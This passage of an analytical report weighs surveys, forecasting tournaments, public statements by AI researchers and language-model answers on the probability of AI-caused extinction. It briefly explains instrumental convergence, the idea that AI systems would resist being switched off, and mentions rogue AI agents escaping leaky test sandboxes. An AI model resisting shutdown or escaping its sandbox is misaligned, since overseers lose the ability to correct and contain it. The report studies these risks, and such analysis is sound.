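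Many respondents must have held a mixture of the two outlooks. Field drew the clusters from correlations between answers, some as weak as 0.25. At that strength, the answer to one question explains only about 6% of the variation in answers to the other. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both.

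Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical concepts, four from AI safety and four from machine learning. One safety concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This is the main argument for expecting AI systems to try to preserve themselves, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 33% for the alignment problem, the general difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

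### Does knowing the arguments make the concerned right?

The survey does not show that unconcerned researchers would change their minds if they read more, or that the concerned researchers are right.

People who find the first argument they read about AI catastrophe convincing will probably read many more, while those who find it silly will stop. After a few years the believers will know all the terms, whether or not the argument was any good. Similarly, astrologers know far more about planetary houses than astronomers do, but their knowledge isn't evidence for astrology.

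The sample includes about ten safety researchers, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. They learn these concepts as part of their job, and people who think the risk is negligible rarely take that job, so this small group could account for most of the correlation across all 111 respondents. Familiarity with a term is also a crude measure of understanding. An engineer could have thought hard about why a system might resist being switched off without ever coming across the phrase "instrumental convergence".

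A sceptic could apply the same reasoning to the most concerned respondents. Field found that they were slightly less familiar with concepts from machine learning, so the sceptic could say that they worry because they don't know how the systems work. Similarly, 55% of the researchers in ESPAI said that people's concerns about future AI risks are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

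Field also ran an experiment that could separate the effect of reading from the choice to read. It randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and asked about the nine statements before and after. One text, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained the alignment problem. Another, a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk, served as a baseline. With 111 people, each text had fewer than thirty readers on average, so only a large effect would stand out. Even a large effect would not show that an argument was sound, because bad arguments sometimes persuade people too.

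ESPAI provides a larger, non-randomised comparison. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% to extinction or disempowerment, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think more about the subject because they are already worried. But those who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome, 15% against 10%, which would not be expected if thinking about AI simply made people more pessimistic.

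Field's result is a reason to trust the lowest estimates a little less. If a researcher calls the risk negligible because people can always switch the system off, but has never considered why a capable system might prevent this, the estimate deserves less weight as evidence against the argument for risk. Whether the right number is 2% or 20% still depends on the arguments themselves.

### From worry to slowing down

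Researchers' views on the speed of AI development are another indication of how worried they are. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the University College London survey, four in ten researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should.

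*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, compared with 35% in ESPAI three years earlier. Researchers may have changed their minds, since AI advanced rapidly in those years. The difference may also reflect who answered and what they could choose, because the ESPAI question did not offer stopping as an option.

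A researcher's preference for slowing down AI does not show how likely they think catastrophe is. Someone who puts extinction at 1% might want to stop because they think no benefit justifies that risk to eight billion lives, while someone who puts it at 10% might want to continue because they think a pause in one country would leave the lead to a less careful country. Others may want a slower pace because of concerns unrelated to extinction, such as jobs or misinformation.

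## How question wording and participation change survey answers

### Who answered and who declined

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take the 2023 ESPAI, and about 15% answered at least one question. AI Impacts considers this rate typical or high for such a survey. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but that suggests a rate of only about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations.

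A low response rate does not make a result wrong by itself. The error depends on how much the people who answered differ from those who did not:

error in the average = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

Here *r* is the response rate. On the general question, respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of 16.2%. If the 85% of invited researchers who did not respond would have averaged 8%, the average for everyone invited would be about 9%, and the survey overstated it by about 7 points. If they would have averaged 16%, the low response rate barely changed the average.

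The case of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, shows how such a difference could arise. He read the questions and declined to take part, telling Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He wanted a careful analysis of particular risks, and thought the survey focused on how much people should worry. If many researchers who consider the risk low stayed away for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

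Most people who declined probably did not know that the survey covered extinction, because the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Some may have recognised the organisers, but in 2022 AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Before reminders, 8% to 9% of recipients replied to each combination of logos. AI Impacts acknowledges that this was not a careful experiment, since other details of the invitations also varied.

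Some researchers may also have opened the survey, disliked it and left. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction. If all of them would have put the risk at zero, including them would lower the share of researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance from 58% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. That is the worst case, and many of them probably left before the third page.

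Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried in the sample, the median estimate would still be 5%.

People who already worried about AI may also have been keener to take part. AI Impacts thinks this is probably true of safety researchers, but only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject, and concern about AI risk is unlikely to have led them to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey.

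These replies make it very unlikely that worried enthusiasts, or sceptics who quit halfway, produced the 5% median. They are much weaker evidence about the four in five researchers who never opened the survey. Counting only respondents who have thought little about the subject removes the enthusiasts, but it cannot add sceptics who never took part. A survey about "the future of AI progress" may also appeal most to people who expect a lot of progress. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have, but twelve answers are far too few to measure how common that objection is.

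Researchers who responded differed in some measurable ways from those who did not. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers overall, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but women made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate of risk.

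Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because Mitchell rarely answers strangers who email to ask for more work. Mitchell suspects that junior researchers are more likely to reply, and also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. People who publish only at those conferences were never invited, so a higher response rate could not fix the omission.

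Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. His objection is to the questions, so it would apply even if all 20,000 researchers had answered them.

### Percentages and odds

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that wording affected the answers to every prediction question in the first round of ESPAI, in 2016, and that earlier research gave no clear guidance on which wording produces better forecasts. Grace and colleagues randomise the wording, which lets them measure its effect but doesn't show which answer is right.

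The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament. The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams. Some respondents gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1-in-X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million.

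A 5% estimate of the chance of extinction is 750,000 times as high as an estimate of 1 in 15 million. In a world of eight billion people, the first means 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

The lower figure, 1 in 15 million for all causes of extinction combined, looks too small. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly 1 in 13,000 over the period people were asked about. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk may be lower, but the total also includes nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. The examples may have lowered people's answers, just as the percentage format raised them.

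The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered. Readers disagreed about this in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One thought the format was enough to explain the drop, because people usually see odds used for rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for things like elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test with two groups. One group would see rare events expressed as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning, and the other would see common events expressed as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples caused the drop, the group shown rare events should give lower estimates even though it answers in percentages.

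It is also unclear how far the result applies to experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But a smaller effect could still be very large. If odds and examples lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000, an estimate of 5% would become 0.0005%.

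### Whether researchers mean 5% when they say it

The median AI researcher in ESPAI also answered 5%, but the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI alone. Some researchers who gave that answer may have meant only that the risk was small but not zero.

AI Impacts doubts that many researchers wrote 5% as a placeholder for a much smaller probability. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many other researchers answered 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as attempts to express a tiny probability. It would be odd if many researchers believed in risks above 10% and many in risks near zero, but hardly any in a risk around 5%. If 5% were often a placeholder, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject might also be expected to give lower probabilities than the rest, but they gave somewhat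 higher ones.

The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks because it assumes that respondents start with a precise belief and round it. Many probably have only a vague feeling that extinction is unlikely, and look for a number that fits. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5% seems low, but if asked for odds, they might express the same feeling as 1 in 10,000. The preceding questions may also have influenced their answers, since about half had answered timing questions that used probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%.

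Treating low answers as almost zero would change the median more than the mean. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave at least 10%. If everyone who gave less really meant almost zero, the median would fall from 5% to almost zero, but the mean would fall only from 16.2% to a little over 13%, because most of it comes from the high answers.

High answers can be unreliable too, because some people say "50%" when they mean they have no idea, as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999. Each such answer adds ten times as much to the mean as a 5% answer does. An experiment that randomly assigned AI researchers to answer in percentages or in odds would be better evidence than any of these arguments. AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the odds effect, which comes from the institute's survey of the public.

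### Naming a worry and giving a probability

ESPAI's extinction questions name the outcome and ask respondents for its probability, while the University College London survey left respondents to raise it themselves. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to that survey from June and July 2024. Only 3.4% of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk.

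Non-response is a bigger concern here than in ESPAI. The London team emailed 99,516 authors and offered no payment, while AI Impacts paid its respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, compared with 14% for ESPAI, and the final dataset covers 4.3% of those invited. They acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

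The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. After an automated method failed, they sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, and human disempowerment for 1.0%. Combining these last two with existential risk would give 8.4% if the three categories did not overlap, close to the figure for misinformation.

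A person's main worry is weak evidence of the probabilities they hold. In one group of 100 researchers, all might put the chance of extinction at 5%, with three naming it as their main worry and the rest naming misinformation or job losses. In another group of 100, 97 might think extinction impossible, while the other three put it at 5% and name it as their main worry. In both groups, 3% name extinction, but the average probability is 5% in the first and 0.15% in the second. A main worry depends on how likely, how bad and how close a danger seems, and on what comes to mind.

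Open and closed questions can produce different rankings even within one survey. When the London researchers chose from a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was among their top three. But when they described their main worry in their own words, only 4.0% of answers concerned privacy and 1.1% concerned the sources of training data. A list reminds people of harms they take seriously but would not have thought to mention, and it lets them choose several.

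The 3.4% is therefore compatible with ESPAI's median of 5%. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, goes too far in suggesting that AI researchers are not concerned about an existential threat, since the question let respondents name only one main worry. Karanam also writes that the answers were not valuable for their predictive power, which is a good reason not to use the 3% as an estimate of risk.

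O'Donovan and colleagues argue that requiring researchers to answer in probabilities, as ESPAI does, hides the diversity and uncertainty of their views. The published answers do vary widely, but a respondent who thinks nobody can sensibly put a number on extinction can express that only by skipping the question. For a thirty-year estimate, ESPAI's questions are still more useful than questions that don't elicit probabilities.

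### Two disputes about a LEAP question

In 2025, LEAP's first round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, with no option for "none of these". In the slow scenario, AI could do roughly half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develop new cures for cancer independently.

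Critics objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. Panellists who expected much less had to choose it anyway, and reading three ambitious descriptions may have raised other panellists' expectations. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute replied that panellists were choosing the closest match, so "slow" included anything slower. They also wanted to limit the number of scenarios because the question already ran to three and a half pages. Some panellists, by contrast, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Todd found that AI has since advanced faster than experts forecast, so the slow scenario looks less ambitious now. But we still cannot tell from the answers how many panellists would have chosen a lower option.

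The other dispute was about what the percentages meant. Panellists had forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, but the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by then. A forecast of a vote share is different from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

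A panellist's expected vote share for rapid progress is

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

where *p* is the probability of rapid progress, *a* is the share of the panel that would recognise it if it happened, and *b* is the share that would choose "rapid" even if it did not happen. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, an answer of 23% implies that *p* is about 16%. If *a* is 70% and *b* is 5%, the same answer implies about 28%. LEAP did not ask for *a* or *b*, so nobody can work back to the probability.

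The institute asked about vote shares because a vote is easy to count, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. It scores them by squared error, so a panellist does best by giving the expected share. Few panellists are likely to have worked this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability. The 23% is therefore probably an average of vote shares from some people and probabilities from others.

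By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and public announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose rapid progress as the closest match. The institute maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

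## Estimates from company insiders, safety researchers and language models

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute chose whom to survey, but many of the best-known probabilities of AI catastrophe come from people who volunteered them in posts, essays and interviews. Nobody selected these people to represent a field. Some have worked with unreleased AI systems, so they may know things that other researchers do not. Many also know one another, and some work for companies with a lot of money at stake.

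### The statements of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries that AI systems could build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that this could lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

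Hubinger's figure for 2056 must also exceed 10%, but how much higher it is depends on when he expects the danger. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over ten years adds up to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty. If he thinks nearly all the risk comes from the arrival of superintelligence in the next decade, the thirty-year figure could be barely higher than 10%.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who now works at the nonprofit Resolution, is more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He does not claim precision, and uses the number to show how many basic disputes about AI remain open. He sets no date, but thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. Reed, summarising an interview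 with him, reports that Irving also thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Most of his 50% therefore probably falls before 2056, but 50% is strictly an upper limit for that period, because people could lose control of AI in the 2030s and die much later.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He also didn't say by when this might happen. An undated probability normally sets an upper limit on the probability by 2056, but an estimate of 10% or more does not, because it has no upper end.

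Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%, according to Doyle. He said this after resigning from Google in 2023, so his deadline falls between 2053 and 2056, and his figure needs almost no conversion to this report's thirty-year period. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a reporter in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That phrase could cover outcomes far milder than extinction.

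Other warnings are conditional on what people do. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the computer scientist David Krueger calls human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Turning this into an overall probability also requires the chance that governments change course and the risk that remains if they do. For example, if someone gives extinction a 60% chance without a change of course and a 10% chance with one, and thinks the two cases equally likely, the overall probability is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

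Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, also warned of permanent loss of control if companies build superintelligence without better alignment. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of this in the very near term. Readers might differ on whether "meaningful" means 2% or 20%.

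| Person | Probability | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Implied figure for the end of 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Within thirty years | About 10% to 20% |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date | At most about 50% |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | At most 25%, for a vague outcome |
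| Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date | No limit either way |
| Krueger | More than 50% | Human extinction | No date, if governments do not change course | No limit either way |

### Sceptics and their reasons

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), which is not quite the same as giving it a probability of zero. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his view that any number is a wild guess, but that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He gave neither a date nor a probability of nuclear war, so his comparison can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe by 2056.

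Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test the agents. If LeCun is right, the incidents are evidence of careless engineering and only weak evidence of whether AI will turn against people. But careless engineering would still be dangerous with more capable systems.

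Other sceptics dispute recursive self-improvement, the step that worries Hubinger most. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects "lossy self-improvement". He argues that AI speeds up some research, but people still have to allocate resources and build the models, and present systems remain weak at intuition and creativity. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes biological risks and cyberattacks on infrastructure seriously.

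Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, compares self-improving AI to attempts to create life in a laboratory. Chemists have made many of the components of a cell but have not got them to sustain one another. AI can improve particular algorithms under human direction, but Klainerman sees no evidence that it can sustain its own progress or invent new conceptual frameworks. These arguments lower the probability of a runaway acceleration, but they have less bearing on catastrophes that do not require one, such as an attack with an AI-designed virus.

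Some apparent disagreements are only about dates. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the idea of extinction by 2030. Someone could agree with him and still accept Hubinger's estimate of 10% for the decade to 2036, or a much higher estimate for the period to 2056.

### Who volunteers an estimate

Public estimates overrepresent whichever group is more eager to speak publicly. Suppose 900 researchers put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 30%, for an average of 4.8%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second speak publicly, the public hears from nine sceptics and twenty worried researchers. The average of their estimates is about 21%, even though everyone has answered honestly.

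Lists of estimates can also leave out sceptics who do speak on the subject. The forum user bardoonii, who collected probabilities from AI safety podcasts, notes that people such as LeCun rarely appear on these podcasts and tend to challenge the premise instead of giving a number.

A similar problem affects a February 2026 survey of attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave at least 70%. The median AI researcher in the 2023 ESPAI gave 5%.

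The summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, and did not mention AI, so the 25% is not an estimate of AI risk alone. Respondents also interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Each respondent's answer is an upper limit on the risk they would assign to the period up to 2056. Much of that risk may still fall before then, because the median respondent gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. They defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, which is easier to meet than the "every task" standard in ESPAI's definition of HLMI.

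In the discussion of the results, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared ideas, given them memos by central figures in the group and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos, but agreed that the event selected for people who worry about existential risk.

Selection can have an even larger effect outside the profession. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The survey used nearly the same question as ESPAI, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median was already between 40% and 60% before it, and rose to between 60%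 and 80% after. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

Self-selection can also keep worried people from studying AI risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had avoided the subject partly because he feared the moral responsibilities that might follow. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles". A newcomer to such a circle may treat 10% as a cautious answer.

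### Inside knowledge, shared circles and money

Company researchers can see how quickly unreleased models are improving and how well safety methods work on them. This advantage may grow. Of the 25 leading researchers interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Lambert is sceptical but acknowledges that many insiders have repeatedly forecast AI's capabilities better than he did.

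Company insiders' knowledge is most useful for estimating when advanced AI will arrive. It is less useful for estimating what happens afterwards, because nobody at any company has observed a superintelligence and the outcome also depends on governments and on defences outside the companies. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is valuable inside information, but getting from it to "more than 10%" still requires judging how likely the company is to find a plan and what happens if it does not.

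Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior staff may worry more because they know more, or because worried people were more likely to join a safety-focused company early and became senior by being there longest.

The September statements were not independent either. Zeteo lists nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who spoke out within 72 hours, many of them in reply to his thread. Several had worked at the same companies. Lambert describes a "religious energy" at the leading laboratories that can distort how their employees see technical progress. Similar estimates from people who share colleagues and reading add less evidence than similar estimates from strangers would.

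Critics also suspect a commercial motive. Warnings about enormously powerful AI may raise a company's valuation and encourage regulation that protects established firms from competitors. Hubinger wrote his post weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. A commercial motive is a poor explanation in Coxon's case, because he gave up his equity to leave, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. More than 1,300 AI company employees had also signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026), though a slowdown could cost their employers money.

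Commercial interest can push estimates down as well. Employees with valuable shares have reason to avoid statements that might lead governments to halt development, and Coxon says executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun runs his own AI company, AMI Labs, and Lambert supports openly released models, whose development governments might restrict if they became more worried. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, and sincere estimates can still be wrong. Hinton describes such probabilities, presumably including his own, as gut feelings.

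### Answers from 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question on extinction or disempowerment, word for word. The question has no deadline, so the answers are not thirty-year probabilities. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points for the models and 23.0 for the researchers.

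Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation. The reported differences between runs suggest that single answers would be only about a quarter more spread out than these averages, so averaging explains little of the fivefold gap.

Such close agreement would be impressive if the models had reached their answers independently. When estimates share errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent estimates they are worth:

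effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of estimates and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two. With no correlation, 241 models count as 241 independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1 they count as fewer than ten, and with 0.5 as about two. Nobody can measure the correlation for this question, because nobody knows the right answer, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high.

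Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes ESPAI's published results, and use similar methods to shape the models' answers. Many of the 241 models also share a developer, with an average of about seven models per developer. Some 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers "are not independent judgments" and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Averaging would also explain the narrow spread, since it hides individual researchers' answers of 0% or 70%. Adding the models' 10% to the survey results as new evidence would probably count some of the same opinions twice.

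Averaging does not obviously explain why the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Newer models agreed more closely with one another but did not give higher estimates. More capable models might have a better basis for judging what AI can do, or they might reproduce the published literature more accurately. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published probabilities out of the training data. If they did, copying those probabilities could not fully explain the estimates.

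## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

ESPAI takes about a quarter of an hour, and respondents earn the same whether or not they answer carefully. Tournaments and standing panels try to get more considered numbers. Their organisers reward accuracy, which encourages participants to look things up. They also ask participants to explain their answers in writing, which can show whether two people who both said 5% had the same event in mind. In a tournament, participants also read and dispute one another's arguments. Organisers of a standing panel ask the same people some questions more than once, so a change in the average answer means that some of them changed their minds, whereas a change between two rounds of ESPAI may only mean that different people replied.

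### Paying for answers that nobody can check yet

Organizers of a tournament in 2022 could not wait until 2100 to score its forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The paper recommends adding reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

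Suppose a participant puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8%, but expects the median superforecaster to say 1% and the median expert 6%. The participant writes down all three numbers, and the organisers score the last two as soon as the tournament closes. The method relies on the idea that careful people tend to get close to the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to study the question carefully.

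Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other people's forecasts, by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group that faced neither kind of scoring. This is encouraging, but the test required questions whose answers became known. If forecasters all share the same mistake about 2100, reciprocal scoring will reward them for it.

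### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for this tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Only about thirty of the experts specialised in AI.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers formed mixed teams, which had to summarise their members' arguments. In the last stage, participants read the arguments of another mixed team and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for all years after 2030 and gave prizes for good written reasons.

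Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports the medians for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years), superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left), superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

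The 2050 column comes closest to a thirty-year estimate. If the extra risk between 2050 and 2100 builds up evenly, the probability of catastrophe by the end of 2056 is about 5.8% for the AI experts and 0.9% for the superforecasters. Adding those six years makes very little difference compared with the roughly sevenfold gap between the groups.

The gap is much wider for extinction by 2050, where the AI experts' median is about 37 times the superforecasters'. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that superforecasters expected about one AI catastrophe in 24 to go on to kill nearly everyone, while AI experts expected more than one in five to do so. The teams' written arguments help to explain the difference. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of hunting them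 down. Others replied that a system might not need to hunt anyone, because it could release engineered diseases or make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else, such as cooling it to suit its machines.

Superforecasters considered nuclear war more than twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2050 (1.83% against 0.73%), but thought AI three times as likely to cause extinction. Despite the superforecasters' low estimates for AI, both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats.

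Participants who predicted other people's forecasts well also tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median for catastrophe by 2050 was 0.5%, a tenth of the figure for all AI experts. If reciprocal scores indicate long-range accuracy, this favours the lower estimates. But five people is a very small sample, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may have already known what the others would predict.

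### Why months of debate changed so little

Four months of argument barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed than if they were weighing the evidence methodically. People can look for such support more safely on distant questions, because they won't soon be proven wrong. As evidence, the paper reports that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how much long-run risk other people would see.

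This evidence is weaker than it seems. Someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give extreme long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones. People commonly overestimate how many others agree with them, whether their beliefs are true or false. Four months of discussion produced many arguments but probably little new evidence, so even careful reasoners who started far apart might have stayed far apart.

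Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy just as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. The comparison is rough because the later question covered extinction from any cause.

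The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no link between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term risk estimates, so their records on other questions do not settle which of those estimates are right.

### Eight weeks with the sceptics and the concerned

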